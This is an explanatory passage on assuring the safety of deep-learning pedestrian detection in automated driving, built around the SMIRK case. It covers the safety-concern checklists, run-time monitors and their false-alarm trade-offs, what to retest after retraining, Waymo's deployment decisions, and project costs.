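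According to RISE, the safety case assumes that the rest of the development complies with ISO 26262, and it provides no assurance for outside software tools.

### Bosch's list of safety concerns

A well-organised safety case can still leave out an important question. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, 2020), published by the car supplier Bosch, provides a checklist of nine concerns that helps to find such gaps. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023) expands the list to fourteen concerns and sorts them into four groups.

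A safety concern, in this sense, is a source of weakness in a network. In one example, a new type of stop sign appears that is unlike any sign the network was trained on. The network fails to recognise it, and the car may not stop. If the network mistakes it for another sign that also requires stopping, the weakness causes no danger. The list focuses on causes because the same wrong output can need different remedies depending on the cause. For instance, more training images for SMIRK's detector would not have helped the construction worker, because the monitor rejected the worker.

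One group of concerns comes from the open world, where nobody can specify an ODD completely and the ODD changes over time. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters, which are missing from many datasets, so a detector would generally classify their riders as pedestrians. SMIRK's ODD allows only what its scripts put on the road, a restriction that no developer of a real car can impose.

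SMIRK addresses concerns about data better. The simulator produces exact labels, and training and testing use different pedestrian figures, so the network cannot pass by memorizing a figure's clothing. The main doubt is how much a real camera's images would differ from the simulated ones.

Other concerns come from the network itself, such as brittleness, where a small change in the input causes a wrong output, and instability from one image to the next. The five-image requirement addresses instability. The safety case excludes deliberate attacks, and it gives little evidence about brittleness because it covers only one kind of weather.

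The last group concerns analysis and evaluation. A good score may not mean the car is safe. SMIRK's tests count a distant child with a badly fitting box as a false detection, although braking for that child would be correct. Training has a similar problem because it normally weights every example equally, while risk depends on how often a situation occurs and how severe the harm would be.

### Run-time monitors

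A run-time monitor watches a network while the car is driving and raises an alarm when the output may be wrong. SMIRK's monitor is a form of the "safety cage" that Swedish engineers favoured in the 2018 workshops. Like Riccio and Tonella's validators, it is an autoencoder, a network that rebuilds familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. The team trained it on the same figures as the detector. If *xᵢ* is the original value of pixel *i* and *x*′*ᵢ* the rebuilt value, the error over *n* pixels is:

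error = (1/*n*) × Σ*ᵢ* (*xᵢ* − *x*′*ᵢ*)²

SMIRK rejects the detection if the autoencoder's error is above 0.004. Applying the autoencoder to the whole image showed promise for recognising nightfall or heavy fog, but a single basic shape was too small to change the error much, so the team applied it only to the area around the detected object. The monitor still could not reliably distinguish a cylinder from a person at close range, so the team switched it off within 10 metres.

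Once SMIRK rejects an object, it treats that object as unfamiliar for the rest of the encounter. This prevents late ghost braking, but if SMIRK wrongly rejects a real pedestrian even once, it will not brake for that person.

SMIRK's monitor checks only what the detector has found, so it cannot detect a missed pedestrian. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) addresses that problem for a lidar detector. Its monitor uses the detector's internal values, which may show that a scene is difficult even when the output looks normal. For each channel in a layer, it calculates the average, spread, maximum and two percentiles. A small network takes these summaries from four successive frames and estimates the probability that the detector has just missed something in the corridor up to 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to each side.

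The test set had 6,019 frames of recorded driving, and the detector missed at least one road user in 918 of them. An engineer can make the monitor more sensitive, but it then raises more false alarms. The last column of the table follows from the published rates.

| Failures caught | False alarms among frames without a miss | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 27% |
| 80% | 50% | 22% |
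| 90% | 64% | 20% |
| 95% | 76% | 18% |

Random alarms would be correct 15% of the time, so the monitor does provide some information. But at the setting that catches 80% of failures, it raises an alarm in 55% of all frames, or about once a second in these recordings, and a car that slowed down at every alarm would be unusable. Yatbaz and colleagues describe the monitor as a lightweight warning signal, not a complete safety mechanism. The detector's own confidence was worse than chance as a warning, probably because frames with missed objects tend to contain more objects, and at least one of those usually gets a high score.

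Another monitor, from *Taming Silent Failures* (2025), did much better on its own test. It caught 29 of 31 failures that the system itself had not detected, and raised no false alarms in 100 normal scenarios. Because these samples are small, the true detection rate could be as low as about 79%, and the false-alarm rate as high as 3.6% of scenarios.

A monitor needs its own tests because it can fail on the same inputs as the detector, particularly if both were trained on the same data. The first version of the monitor in *EvoEye* (2026) detected none of the unsafe frames in a hard test set. After a search for its weaknesses and further training, it detected some of those frames, but its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was still below 50%. Testers also have to run the detector and monitor together, as SMIRK's construction worker shows, and test what the car does after an alarm.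 SMIRK leaves the driving to the human, but a driverless car needs a safe response, such as slowing down without being hit from behind.

### What to repeat after retraining

AMLAS records each stage's inputs and outputs, so a team can trace which items become out of date when the network is replaced. For SMIRK, this gives roughly the following.

| Change | What to repeat | What can stay |
|---|---|---|
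| Retrain the detector on the same data | Choice of confidence threshold, all tests of the network, simulated drives | Hazards, requirements, data checks |
| Add training images | The same, plus the data checks and the monitor's training and tests | Hazards, requirements |
| Extend the ODD, for example to night | Everything from the hazard analysis onwards | Old test scenarios, rerun on the new network |
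| Change only the braking code | Simulated drives | Tests of the network alone |

The team can also run out of verification data. If it adds the construction worker to the training data, it needs another unfamiliar figure to test on, and it has already used all eight.

In ordinary software, engineers can often choose regression tests by finding the ones that run the changed code. That does not work for a retrained network, because its behaviour may have changed on any input. Running a network on stored images takes little time, so a team can repeat all of those tests. It has to be more selective with simulated drives, which take longer.

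The selection should include every scenario that once revealed a serious failure and at least one scenario for each safety requirement. The team can find more by running the old and new networks on the same unlabelled recordings and looking for disagreements. People then need to label only those moments, and the team turns the most dangerous ones into simulated drives. This method cannot find errors that both networks make, so the team also needs some new, randomly chosen recordings.

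The comparison should count new failures separately. Suppose the old network missed 100 of 10,000 pedestrians and the new one misses 80. The new network may have corrected 60 misses and introduced 40 new ones. If the 40 newly missed pedestrians are mostly children close to the car, the update is worse despite its better score.

### How a company decides to deploy

Even after a system meets a list of requirements, its developer still has to decide whether to release it. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes how the company makes that decision when it introduces new software, extends the ODD or removes the human driver. The criterion is the absence of unreasonable risk. Safety issues go through several tiers of review, and experts weigh the results of all the company's test methods together. If they find a critical problem, Waymo delays the change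 until engineers have dealt with it.

It makes sense to leave room for judgement, because no single score could have settled whether SMIRK should accept more missed pedestrians in return for less ghost braking. But judgement also makes the decision hard to check, and critics object that outsiders cannot see the evidence behind a company's safety case. Such access matters because it lets outsiders find problems. The SMIRK project published its evidence, so anyone can compare its 1% limit with the 3% in the results, or count the pairs in its scenarios.

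Without such access, outsiders cannot fully diagnose failures like Waymo's with school buses. The software release involved presumably went through a readiness review, but outsiders cannot tell whether that review lacked a suitable school-bus test or included one that the software passed, and each case would need a different remedy.

Companies have reasons for secrecy besides competition. SMIRK's industrial partners were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability, and Borg and colleagues warn that legal discussions can stall a research project completely. A confidential assessment by an independent body avoids some of these problems, but the public must then trust the assessor.

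### What the work costs

The SMIRK project lasted two years and built on earlier work by several of the same partners. Its safety case has ten authors from six organisations. Training the detector was probably one of the smaller tasks, since it took only ten passes through the data. The team put much more effort into specifications, inspections, independent tests and agreement on what counts as a false detection.

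Data would cost a real project far more than it cost SMIRK. SMIRK's scripts generated 185 gigabytes of images and annotations, and the simulator labelled every pedestrian automatically. For a real car, drivers have to record many different people in many places, and staff must draw and check the labels. Rare cases take the most effort per image, because a team must wait for them or stage them. Storage was a problem even for SMIRK, because none of the partners volunteered to host the data in the long term. A national AI organisation eventually agreed to do it.

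Simulation needs computing time and people who can judge whether it is realistic. Borg and colleagues note that anyone can see whether a simulated pedestrian looks right, but it takes a sensor expert to judge a simulated radar signature. Abrecht and colleagues list system, machine-learning, data, test and safety engineers among the technical staff involved. The testers should be separate from the developers, so a small team cannot save money by giving both jobs to the same people.

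Much of the specification work carries over from one release to the next, but a company has to pay for testing, the review of new failures and fresh verification data each time it retrains the component.
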